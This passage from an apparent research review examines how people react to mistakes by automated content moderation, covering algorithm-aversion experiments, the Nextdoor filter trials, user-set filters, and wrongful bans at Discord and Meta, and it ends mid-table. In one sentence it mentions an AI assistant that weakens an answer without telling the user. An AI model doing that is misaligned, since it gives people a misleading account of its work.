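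The model in that study also predicted poorly, though better than the participants. Its predictions would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, against $1.38 for the participants' predictions, so more than four in five of them fell outside the range that earned money. A classifier that passes 98% of harmless posts fails far less often, but its users get a less accurate picture of its record than these participants got of the model's, because they see some of its errors and almost none of its correct passes.

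People are much more willing to use a model they know is imperfect if they can change some of its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports a follow-up study in which 288 people predicted how high school students had scored on a maths test. All knew that the available model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its predictions unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule half of the predictions, 73% did.

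People were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust it, but how much they could adjust it hardly mattered. In a second study of 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust it by only 2. People with some control also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model. A third study found that people with some control were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use the model again.

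The participants could adjust the result by two percentiles, and they knew this before they committed themselves. Someone whose post has been removed can't adjust the decision that way, and an appeal gives them some say only after the harm is done. The experiments are therefore better evidence for letting people adjust a filter in advance than for the idea that an appeal soothes them.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, where most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance also chose the model. Algorithm aversion in these experiments is mainly a reaction to seeing errors, and people who have seen none may well prefer the machine.

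Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how strongly people react to mistakes by a more modern tool. They showed 577 American adults an AI system that attempted ten diagrams and got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value at the success rate shown |
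|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the reward multiplied by the share of diagrams that the tool got right. The tool's value falls by 20 cents from the top row to the bottom, but the bids fall by only 6 cents. People reacted to errors much less than the drop in value would justify, and they undervalued the most reliable version by the widest margin. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some of the low bids may reflect doubts about their own skill. The experiment shows that people don't always abandon a machine after a few mistakes, but it had no human competitor, so it cannot show whether they would have forgiven a person more.

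When a person works with the machine, the person may take the blame. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 219 participants judged a technician who had AI support. When the technician failed, all three measures of trust in the technician fell, while no measure of trust in the AI fell significantly. The analysis did not test whether trust fell more for the technician than for the AI, so the contrast is only suggestive. Human reviewers who approve a classifier's flags are in a similar position, and users may hold them responsible for the classifier's errors.

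### Human and automated moderators compared

People can disagree indefinitely about whether a moderation decision was right, whereas a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) tested whether that uncertainty counts against AI. Nearly 400 people spent two days on what they believed was a new social network for sharing pictures of food. They saw a harassing comment, either plainly harsh or ambiguous, and a notice saying it had been moderated. The notice named an AI system, other users or no moderator at all.

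Participants trusted the decision less and saw less accountability in the system when an AI moderated the comment than when other users did, especially if the comment was ambiguous. Newswise goes further, reporting that trust was about the same for both when the comment was clearly harassment. Ratings of fairness and objectivity did not differ between the two. Participants apparently did not suspect the AI of bias but doubted that it could handle cases requiring interpretation, which matches the negative machine heuristic. However, the experiment did not include a clearly mistaken removal, so it measured doubt about uncertain decisions rather than anger at wrong ones.

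For Molina and Sundar's *When AI moderates online content* (2022), 676 people interacted with a system that classified posts for hate speech or suicidal thoughts. Overall, they trusted AI as much as human moderators. They trusted it more when they thought of machines as accurate and objective, and less when they thought of them as incapable of subjective judgement. Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* adds that participants who contributed their own terms to the AI's word list trusted it just as much as a human editor, which resembles the effect of adjustable forecasts. With about 38 people in each of its 18 conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in trust between AI and humans.

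Neither experiment compares the two with other ways of deciding. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about nine posts, nearly all chosen because people disagreed strongly about them. Each participant saw four decisions, one each from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The researchers randomized whether each decision left the post up or took it down. Participants answered five questions about each decision, such as whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it. Their answers were added up to give a legitimacy score between 5 and 25.

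Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 points higher than juries. Algorithms scored 0.78 points lower than contractors, though this gap could easily be due to chance. Agreement with the decision mattered more than any of these differences, with each additional step of agreement on the rating scale raising the score by 1.87 points.

The same data can test more directly whether people punish machines more severely for being wrong. If they do, disagreement with a decision should lower the algorithm's score more than the scores of the other processes. Pan and colleagues estimated this extra effect at 0.06 points per step, which is practically zero. With only 93 participants, the true figure could be as high as about half a point, so a moderate penalty remains possible. The results do not fit an extreme penalty, in which users disregard a contractor's bad decision but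 not a machine's.

At the end, participants named the processes that they found most and least trustworthy and impartial. Some named more than one.

| | Most trusted | Least trusted | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

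About half of the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial process, but more of them named it the process they trusted least than the one they trusted most. Both predictions about machines are partly right. People credit software with having no agenda, but that is not enough to make them trust its judgement. Many participants would accept its decisions only under conditions such as human oversight.

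A recent study from the University of Vienna found a clearer preference for humans. Wiesner (2026), in *Tackling (misleading) incivility online*, surveyed a representative sample of 572 Austrian internet users about invented cases. The cases varied by the type of comment (insult or misinformation), the moderator (human or AI), the action taken, and whether the moderator gave an explanation. Respondents accepted moderation by humans more readily than moderation by AI. They also generally favoured deleting insults but preferred a more interactive response to misinformation, such as a reply that counters it. Pan and colleagues' estimate also leaned towards humans, so a real but modest preference for humans would explain both results.

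Users can prefer human moderators in principle and still prefer the machine's decisions in practice. Barnoy's respondents judged ten comments from AOL without knowing how anyone else had ruled. OpenWeb's AI system and the professional moderators disagreed about four of the comments. Most users agreed with the AI on three of these and split almost evenly on the fourth, though four comments are a very small sample.

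Whether people flag harassment may depend more on whether a site identifies a source of moderation than on whether that source is AI or other users. In *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?*, Bhandari, Ozanne and colleagues recorded whether participants flagged a second harassing comment after seeing a moderated one. Participants flagged less when the site had identified a source of moderation, presumably because they thought their help was unnecessary. Whether that source was AI or other users affected flagging only indirectly, by changing what participants thought was normal behaviour on the site.

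### Mistakes that a person would not make

Errors that no attentive person would make seem absurd, so they look worse than other errors that do the same damage. Examples include a Reddit filter removing a comment because "entrenched" contains "tren", and a Discord user losing an account over a chessboard.

Madhavan and colleagues (2006), in *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust*, studied how an automated aid's mistakes on easy tasks affect people's trust in it. Participants looked for targets using an aid that missed some on easy trials for one group and on difficult trials for another. Those who saw the easy misses trusted the aid less on difficult trials and disagreed with it more often there, even though it missed no targets on those trials. They also performed worse overall. A second experiment found similar effects for misses and false alarms.

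The same pattern appears in ratings of AI for trains. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), 33 people rated a simulated AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. Missing somebody lowered its rating by roughly 30 points out of 100, and the drop was about 12 points larger if the person was easy to see. The absurdity of an error therefore lowered the rating further, but most of the drop came from the error itself.

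Across Müller's three experiments, how close people were to the tracks influenced ratings the most. Participants knew that the AI was only meant to detect people and could not assess danger, but they still marked it down more for missing someone at risk. Users of a social network may likewise blame a classifier for ignoring a conversation it never received. That complaint is reasonable only if directed at the platform, which chose to let the classifier decide without the conversation.

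Outside the laboratory too, unreasonable errors discourage people from using AI. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) describes a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Some of its answers were equally uninformative but differed in how similar they were to what a helpful person might have said. The less reasonable answers reduced people's trust and made them less likely to keep using the chatbot.

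When an automated system misjudges an obvious post, people seem to infer that it is incompetent in general. The same inference is usually sound for human moderators. Suppose half of a platform's moderators are careful and misjudge one obvious post in 1,000, while the other half are careless and misjudge one in 50. A moderator who gets an obvious post wrong then has a 95% chance of being careless. Now suppose that all classifiers have odd blind spots, so that even the good half misjudge one obvious post in 100, while the bad half misjudge one in 50. The same mistake now implies only a 67% chance that the classifier is a bad one, because good classifiers make such mistakes too.

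Evidence suggests that people do not make this adjustment. *Human Learning about AI* finds that people project human similarity onto AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), subjects' predictions of what the language model GPT-4o would choose were much closer to the average human choice than to the model's actual choice.

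The easy-error effect is not universal. Anthis and colleagues expected participants to bid less for a tool that failed on simple diagrams than for one that failed on complicated ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that people can accept errors that follow a different pattern from a person's once they understand the pattern, as they do with calculators, which are excellent at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to spot. Users see moderation errors one at a time, usually without being given a reason, so they have little chance to learn where a classifier is weak. Madhavan and colleagues recommend telling people specifically what an automated aid cannot do.

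A narrower inference from an absurd mistake is often correct. The "entrenched" removal is strong evidence that the filter will remove other comments containing the same four letters, though not that it will miss a death threat. A fixed rule repeats its error for everyone who uses the word, while human mistakes are scattered. Doubts about how well software handles context also have some basis. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation tools, found that they over-moderate some speech about social groups and under-moderate other hateful speech. Someone from a group whose ordinary language sets off a classifier can reasonably distrust it on that subject, even if it is more accurate than a human moderator overall.

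### Judging other people's posts

Participants in the forecasting and diagram experiments could lose a little money, but those in the moderation experiments and in the survey by Lammerts and colleagues judged what happened to other people's posts. Pan and colleagues chose bystanders deliberately, because most users never take part in a moderation dispute and an institution's legitimacy depends on the public's attitude towards it. But unlike bystanders, people who lose a post of their own may care who made the decision because they want to know whether anyone can reverse it.

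A platform could study people whose posts were wrongly removed without deceiving them. A classifier and a human moderator could judge the same posts independently, and the platform could remove the posts that both judged to break the rules. It could then truthfully tell a random half of the affected users that software had made this judgment, and the other half that a moderator had. Later reviews would identify the mistaken removals. If the wrongly flagged users in one group appealed more often or left the platform sooner, the difference would be due to whether they blamed software or a person, since both groups would have faced the same kind of mistake.

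## Filters that hide content from the reader

When a filter hides a harmless post from a reader, the reader usually has no way of finding out. Suppose the filter in the earlier worked example screens one person's feed. Out of every 1,000 posts, it hides about 29, of which 20 are harmless, and lets one harmful post through. The reader sees the harmful post but not the 20 harmless ones, so a reader who complains will probably ask for a stricter filter.

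Someone who happily uses this kind of filter for years never sees the content it wrongly hides, so their satisfaction is not evidence that they accept its mistakes. The same is true of someone whose AI assistant weakens an answer without telling them.

### Two trials on Nextdoor

Nextdoor is a social network for neighbours, who join with their real names and home addresses. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* reports two randomized trials there, each with 100,000 members, half of whom got a filter. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, which two academics analysed.

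The first trial took place in the United States in 2022. The filter hid a comment only if at least one member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Members with the filter could switch any discussion from "Filter Comments" to "All Comments". Over 30 days, the filter cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, probably because many people had read them before anyone reported them.

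The second trial, which began in November 2023 and covered four English-speaking countries, removed that delay. Perspective, a free Google tool that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1, rated posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them. If a post or comment scored 0.70 or more, the filter hid it from the newsfeed and suppressed notifications about it. Over 60 days, views of offensive posts fell by 95% and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

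In both trials, the filters had no significant effect on how often members visited, how many posts, comments and advertisements they viewed, or how much they wrote. Members with a filter also wrote about as much offensive material as those without one. The only exception was in the second trial, where the average toxicity of the comments people viewed fell by 4.8% with the filter and 2.6% without it. A filter that hides toxic comments should produce roughly that difference even if nobody changes their behaviour.

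The trials were large enough to detect very small average differences, but for most participants there was nothing for the second filter to hide. In a subsample of 40,000, 69% had not visited Nextdoor in the 30 days before the trial, and 93% had seen no offensive post or comment in that time. When the researchers repeated the analysis for the 2,828 people who had seen such content, they again found no change in how much these people used the site or wrote, though a modest effect could go undetected in a group of that size.

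Neither trial measured how many of the hidden posts were harmless. The second used Perspective's score both to decide which posts to hide and to decide which posts counted as offensive, so hiding a friendly post with a high score would have counted as a success. The 95% figure therefore measures how thoroughly the filter hid what Perspective flagged, but not how often Perspective was right.

### What an unused control means

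In Nextdoor's first trial, members switched to "All Comments" in under 1% of the cases where the control appeared. Some members were probably content with the filter, but others may not have noticed the control or realized that it meant comments were hidden. Many may not have been interested in reading more comments.

Some members may have revealed the hidden comments once, found a harmless one, forgiven the mistake and never looked again. Others may have disliked the filter but found it too tedious to switch off separately for every post. Both reactions would produce the same low figure, and the members weren't asked what they thought.

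The figure is also a share of the times the control appeared, not a share of members. If members saw the control ten times each on average, a rate below 1% could still mean that nearly 10% of them had used it once to check what the filter was doing.

Unchanged behaviour is just as hard to interpret. A member who learned that the filter had hidden a neighbour's harmless comment might resent the mistake but still visit Nextdoor just as often, because no other network covers their street.

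### When a hidden filter does change behaviour

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested a more intrusive filter and found clearer effects. The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group without notice, and it continued for six weeks. It hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared in their browsers.

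People in this group spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, or about 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent about 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, even though the extension did not hide anything they wrote.

The extension hid text with a toxicity score above 0.3, where the score predicts the share of people who would call the text toxic. If the scores were accurate, some of the hidden text would have seemed acceptable to nearly 70% of people. If the majority's view also defines the correct label, all hidden text that scored below 0.5 was a false positive. People with the filter were no more likely to drop out of the study than those without it. This is weak evidence that they tolerated the errors, because the extension gave no notice of what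 it was hiding and so they had little chance to object.

The drop in Facebook use is not good evidence of resentment either, because people may spend less time on a site when a filter has improved it. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Toxic posts seem to provoke curiosity, so a filter that removes them removes a reason to keep reading. Yet people also seemed to want more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones, although they did not want more for posts that were merely profane.

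Several differences could explain why this study found effects and the Nextdoor trials did not. This study's participants used social media heavily on desktop computers, and the extension hid a sizeable share of what they would have read. Most people in the second Nextdoor trial rarely visited the site, and there was hardly any offensive content to hide from them. The two studies also used different scoring tools, so a score of 0.3 on one is not directly comparable to a score of 0.70 on the other.

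### Hiding compared with deleting

When a comment is hidden, its author may be as unaware of it as readers are. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, compared hiding with deletion on Facebook, using 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. (Cheng worked at Meta, Facebook's owner.) A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment unless readers switched to viewing all comments. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author.

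Comments that score just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike. If the two groups of commenters later behave differently, the likely reason is that Facebook acted on one group's comments and mostly left the other's alone. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this comparison to estimate the effect of each action, allowing for cases where Facebook acted below a threshold or failed to act above it. The table shows the estimates for commenters who had not recently broken the rules.

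| Change over the next seven days, per author | Effect of hiding | Effect of deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments written | −0.57 (could be chance) | −4.55 |
| Actions by Facebook against their comments | +0.007 (could be chance) | −0.117 |

People whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold wrote about 13 comments in that week, and Facebook took action against each of them 0.23 times on average. Deletion cut later rule-breaking by roughly half. After four weeks, the estimated drop in commenting had shrunk to 2 comments and could have been due to chance, but the drop in rule-breaking had lasted.

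The Nextdoor researchers attribute the difference between hiding and deletion to what commenters were told. They received a warning when a comment was deleted but no message when it was hidden. This explanation is plausible, but Facebook always combined the warning with deletion, and the two thresholds applied to different comments. The deletion estimate also mostly compares deletion with hiding, because comments just below the deletion threshold were already candidates for hiding. A proper test would hide the same kind of comment in two groups and notify the commenters in only one.

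In discussions with up to 20 comments, deleting a comment also reduced rule-breaking by the other participants, who saw no sign that it had gone. The notice sent to the comment's author therefore cannot directly explain the whole effect. The author may have calmed down after the warning and given the others less to react to.

The study did not check how many hidden comments were harmless. People whose comments Facebook hid by mistake presumably carried on like everyone else whose comments it hid. Their lack of reaction is much better evidence that hiding is hard to notice than that commenters accept it.

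### Filters that people set for themselves

People notice more when they operate a filter themselves. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, interviewed 24 social media users for about 80 minutes each. Every participant tried four controls on a simulated feed of 30 comments:

- a switch that removed all toxic comments
- a list of words to block
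- a slider for how toxic a comment had to be before the filter removed it
- a slider for how many of the toxic comments to remove

Whenever a control removed a comment, the feed showed a mild one instead, so it never looked shorter. Participants kept moving between the settings and the feed to see what had changed. Two found the feed too positive with the switch on. The effects of the word list were easy to predict, but it blocked words regardless of context. One Australian pointed out that people in Australia constantly use a word that is highly offensive elsewhere, usually without meaning any harm.

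Many participants hesitated to choose strict settings because they feared missing something. One worried more about losing important posts than about seeing toxic ones. Another, who had received rape threats, wanted to see threatening posts because they could warn her of danger offline. A third wanted to know if anyone she followed began posting misogynistic content, so that she could unfollow them. Hiding even correctly flagged posts could harm these people, because the posts contained information they needed.

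Participants also distrusted settings they could not interpret. Several thought "toxicity" was subjective, and one could not see why the slider rated one insult as worse than another. Sample comments for each level helped, but one participant objected that reading them meant seeing what she wanted to avoid. Some would have preferred fewer levels because they saw so little difference between neighbouring ones.

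Choosing a filter setting could make people less forgiving of some errors. One participant told Jhaver and colleagues that the more time she spent curating her feed, the more it irritated her when something unwanted appeared. She may have felt her effort entitled her to better results. If others react similarly, choosing their own settings could make people more annoyed by unwanted posts that get through, but more accepting of posts hidden by mistake, because they asked for a strict filter.

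Other participants did not want to set up filters at all. One used social media to relax at lunch and did not want to spend time customizing it for free. The researchers had favoured applicants who were familiar with such tools or likely to benefit from them, so the general public may be even less willing. People who never open the settings get the platform's default without having chosen it.

People who face frequent abuse can benefit more from filters, but false positives can also harm them more. For *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 disabled social media users, then held eight focus groups to discuss mock-ups of AI filters for ableist comments. Participants didn't use a working version, so their views on the new designs are predictions about how they would feel.

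A few people had used word filters in practice. One found that a ready-made filter on the streaming site Twitch blocked words he did not consider offensive. Another filtered words from a pornographic account's repeated comments, but the comments kept coming. A third blocked the word "herbal" to stop people from advertising miracle cures for her illness, then worried that she would also lose genuine comments about herbal tea.

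Most participants preferred choosing which types of abuse to filter over setting an overall level, because the types were easier to understand and some hurt them much more than others. One could joke about patronizing comments but felt unsafe when people fetishized her. Another compared calling a comment "mildly ableist" to asking whether a punch in the face had been mild.

Participants doubted that AI could tell an insult from a word that disabled people have reclaimed, such as "cripple". One woman feared that a filter would damage her relationships with other disabled people, who were hard to find where she lived. To limit such mistakes, participants suggested exempting friends' accounts and adding one button to test the filter and another to undo its decisions.

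Most also liked content warnings, which cover a comment but let the reader open it. Some participants in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* likewise felt that blurring and warnings let them choose whether to look. But a warning also draws attention to what it covers. Most of the people Heung and colleagues spoke to thought a "view original comment" button would be too tempting to resist, and one expected to click it about 80% of the time.

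By contrast, the rate on Nextdoor was under 1%. People may overestimate how often they would click, but the situations also differ. Nextdoor's control revealed the filtered comments in a discussion among neighbours, while the mock-up covered a single insult accusing the reader of faking a disability. Fourteen of the 23 participants were content creators or influencers, and several creators felt they needed to know what people were saying about them. The rate at which readers uncover hidden comments on one service is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

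### Changing a post instead of hiding it

Some posts contain both something upsetting and something the reader wants to see. For *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) interviewed 12 people about such posts. One man with an eating disorder wanted to see his friends gathering at restaurants but could not bear to look at the food. He could block his friends or put up with the pictures, but he didn't want to do either.

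The researchers then built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that changes the upsetting part of a post and is designed to preserve the rest. Users describe in their own words what they want to avoid. AI models scan the user's feed for it and select an alteration, such as blurring a phrase, removing food from a photograph or redrawing it in the style of an impressionist painting. A badge marks each altered post, and the user can click through to the original.

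Fifteen people with self-reported sensitivities set up their own filters and browsed their own Reddit feeds in sessions of about an hour. They said they felt more in control. One said the badges were essential to trust because they helped her understand the filter even when it failed. Participants also valued being able to see the original when the filter had altered too much.

Some participants welcomed occasional failures because they were afraid of creating a bubble for themselves. One thought it psychologically unhealthy to feel in complete control of what she saw. These people knew about the failures and still valued the tool, which is closer to forgiveness than anything measured on Nextdoor. But participants used it for only an hour, which is a short time to get annoyed, and some saw so little content matching their filters that they went looking for it. In a manual check of sampled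 posts, about 7% of altered images contained a false positive, meaning a change that did not match the user's filter.

Twelve of the 15 compared two altered versions of each of 10–15 posts in a second study. One woman wanted a random photograph of animal cruelty covered completely, but for a news story she had been following about an injured dog, she preferred an impressionist version that kept her informed. Others disliked alterations that left them guessing. Blurred text made one person more curious, and another felt that a seamless removal was hiding something and started imagining what. A third found it easier to stop thinking about an image when a warning explained why it was covered.

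People are less willing to have a post softened when the upsetting part is an insult. Most participants in the study by Heung and colleagues disliked the idea of AI rewording ableist comments, which they found dishonest or patronizing. One called the result "diet ableism". Participants wanted to know what the person had really said, partly so they could report it, and they pointed out that everyone else would still see the original. Altering a photograph of dinner may have caused less offence because the photograph has no hostile author.

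### Seeing, undoing and choosing

Participants in these interviews wanted to see when a filter had acted, undo its decisions and choose its settings. Each of these could plausibly make mistakes easier to forgive. Readers could notice a mistake and easily reverse it, and they would be partly responsible for mistakes caused by settings they chose. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from what people say they prefer.

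| Feature | What researchers have tested or measured | What readers report |
|---|---|---|
| A visible trace | No trial above compared the same filter with and without one | Badges and specific warnings help them trust a filter |
| Reversibility | Nextdoor members rarely used the control, but all members with the filter had it | They want to undo mistakes and open originals |
| A chosen setting | Experiments on other tasks, such as forecasting | They want their own filters, if the settings are clear and quick to use |

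Everyone who used DIY-MOD had all three features, so its study can't show which of them mattered. The best experimental evidence on control comes from forecasting, where Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions slightly. But those people saw each prediction before they changed it, while a reader who sets a slider usually can't see the posts it will hide.

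A platform could separate the effects by giving everyone the same filter and randomly varying whether it shows that a post was hidden, whether readers can restore the post, and whether they choose the filter's strictness. It would also need people to check a sample of the hidden posts, because otherwise it could not distinguish readers who tolerate mistakes from readers whose filter has made none.

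Leaving a visible trace of hidden posts could also reduce trust in the filter. The filter in the opening example seemed nearly perfect while its mistakes were invisible. If the reader opened all 29 hidden posts, they would find 20 harmless ones and conclude that the filter was wrong about two-thirds of the time when it hid a post.

To find those mistakes, the reader would also have to look at nine harmful posts. Some word filters partly avoid this problem by moving matching posts to a separate folder for review, much as email services do with suspected spam. Readers could then look for mistakes when they felt up to it, rather than deciding whether to uncover each hidden post as they scrolled past. None of these studies tested such a folder with readers.

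## Wrongful removals and bans, and what repairs trust

People who lose an account notice quickly and may lose photographs, contacts and income on the same day, whereas a reader might never miss 20 harmless posts removed by a filter. BNN Bloomberg (2025) cited a BBC report that more than 500 people had contacted the BBC about bans by Meta. One of them, Yassmine Boussihmed, had more than 5,000 followers on the account she used to promote her dress shop. Knowles (2026), in *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*, describes a mother near Chicago who lost access to the diabetes support group she used for her daughter.

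Many of these bans also came with an accusation. We Got This Covered's *I was very hurt* reports that Meta suspended the Instagram account of Megan Conte, a high school history teacher in Ontario, and wrongly accused her of posting content related to child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. She found this especially hurtful because of her job, and she could find nobody to contact about it. In a BBC report that RTC89FM reposted, a man described losing sleep and feeling isolated while facing such an accusation. A false flag for child abuse implies something about the user's character, unlike an email assistant's failure to spot a meeting request. Some of the people who wrote to the BBC also feared that the police would become involved.

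A ban also removes the usual way of rebuilding trust, which is seeing the service work properly for months after a mistake. People who have lost their accounts can't see this, because the mistake is their last experience of the service.

### Reddit users who lost a post

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), the Reddit survey mentioned earlier, asked people about their own posts within hours of losing them. The researchers' program sampled recent posts from across the site, waited three hours for moderators to act, and then sent each removed post's author an invitation with a link to the post. About 8% of the people invited completed the survey, leaving 907 usable responses. Most respondents were young men, and 61% lived in the United States.

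Of the surveyed users whose posts were removed, 60% disagreed that the removal was fair and 24% agreed. Most, 849 people, also explained their feelings in their own words. Of those 849, 37% did not know why their post had been removed, 29% were frustrated, 18% accepted the removal as appropriate and 12% were indifferent. Only 4% complained about automated tools, while 16% complained about communication, including one person who did not mind the removal but thought it was "not ok that I didn't get informed".

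About 42% of the Reddit users surveyed did not know their post had been removed until they received the survey invitation, because most communities did not notify users of removals and the post still appeared on the user's own profile. Dozens replied to the researchers in surprise.

Although 60% of participants thought the removal was unfair, only 34% said they were unlikely to post in that community again. So at least a quarter thought it was unfair but did not say they were unlikely to return. A platform that tracked only whether people came back would miss this dissatisfaction.

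Jhaver and colleagues then estimated which circumstances were associated with a more favourable view of the removal, adjusting for age, education, gender and experience on Reddit. In the table, 0 means no association, and numbers further from 0 mean a stronger association.

| Circumstance | Thought the removal fair | Expected to post again |
|---|---|---|
| Received an explanation | +0.38 | +0.09 |
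| Suspected beforehand that the post would be removed | +0.33 | +0.08 |
| Noticed the removal before the survey | +0.27 | Could be chance |
| Found the community's rules clear | +0.17 | +0.22 |
| Spent longer writing the post | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Read the rules before posting | −0.31 | Could be chance |

Explanations had the strongest association with perceived fairness. They helped most when they told the author something new. Whether the author thought a person or a bot had sent them made no detectable difference, possibly because moderators often use the same prewritten text either way. However, the study did not assign explanations at random. Moderators may be more likely to explain a removal when the author has plainly broken a rule, and those authors would be more likely to accept it even without an explanation.

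The paper's abstract states that people who read the guidelines were more likely to find the removal fair, but the regression shows that they were less likely to. People who merely noticed that a community had rules did rate the removal slightly fairer, which may explain the discrepancy. Those who read the rules had better grounds for a grievance because they had tried to comply. If reading the rules prevents most genuine violations, moderators will have misjudged a larger share of the readers who still lose posts.

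Jhaver and colleagues did not check whether any removal was a mistake, so their survey shows how people react to losing a post whether or not the removal was justified. Respondents included self-described trolls who expected to lose their posts and an autistic woman who had put considerable effort into asking a disability community for advice.

### Discord's bans over chessboards

In July 2026 the chat service Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts since May. Its safety system compares uploaded images with known harmful material. PhotographyTalk's *Discord Wrongly Banned 8,200 Users Over Grid Images* explains how one common form of such matching, perceptual hashing, generally works:

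1. Software converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it.
2. It divides the small image into blocks and scores each one for brightness.
3. The scores form a short fingerprint, which the software compares with the fingerprints of known harmful images.

The fingerprint ignores colour and fine detail, so it can still recognise a harmful image after someone has altered it slightly. For the same reason, two unrelated pictures with similar layouts can get similar fingerprints. Chessboards and Minecraft item inventories, for example, are both grids of squares, and without the detail they look much like any other grid. The operator sets the threshold for how close two fingerprints must be to count as a match.

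According to Discord's statement, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), similarity matching can produce false positives, so staff review flagged content before the company acts. The system is meant to pause the user's uploads during the review, but a bug made it ban the account instead. The same bug kept accounts banned even after staff had cleared them.

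Without the bug, the matching software would have made the same mistakes, but someone who posted a chessboard would only have been unable to upload pictures for a while, and might have blamed a slow connection. With the bug, they lost their account over the same flag. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, mentions a user who reported being permanently suspended for child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot.

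Discord gave two slightly different totals. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, counted about 200 users banned over the latest weekend for grid-like images and about 8,000 more since May for other harmless images, or about 8,200 in all. Discord's support team counted around 8,200 accounts from May to the previous week and another 200 at the weekend, or about 8,400 in all. Vishnevskiy may have rounded 8,200 down to 8,000, or the support team may have counted the weekend's bans twice. Headlines that attribute all the bans to grids are wrong, since Vishnevskiy attributed only about 200 to them.

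Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) points out that Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bug hit roughly one in 24,000 of them. Such a low rate gives little idea of what happened to each person, but it helps explain how the bans could continue for about two months. According to Dellinger, the company finally noticed them after the 200 bans in one weekend. Those users shared an absurd and recognisable trigger, so they could easily see that they had the same problem. The 8,000 before them had posted a wider variety of pictures, and each may have thought the ban was a one-off. A company that relies on complaints may therefore hear about a small cluster of memorable errors before a much larger number of scattered ones.

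### Meta's bans and automated appeals

Discord agreed with its users that the bans were wrong, but Meta and its users have disagreed since at least the summer of 2025 about how common wrongful bans are. The Annapurna Express reported in *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans* that Meta admitted a fault affecting Facebook Groups but denied a broader problem, and that it overturned some bans when journalists raised them. Meta also removed 635,000 accounts that July over sexualized content involving children, so the enforcement had a serious purpose.

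In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would make more of the decisions about which accounts break its rules and handle more of the appeals. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation into what followed. By July, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. TechRound, CTV News and SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) describe other cases, some from before the change.

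| Account holder | What Meta alleged | What happened on appeal | Later result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camille Hanson, who teaches English online | Fraud and deception | Refused after a week, with no further review allowed | Meta said it would delete her data permanently | Constantin |
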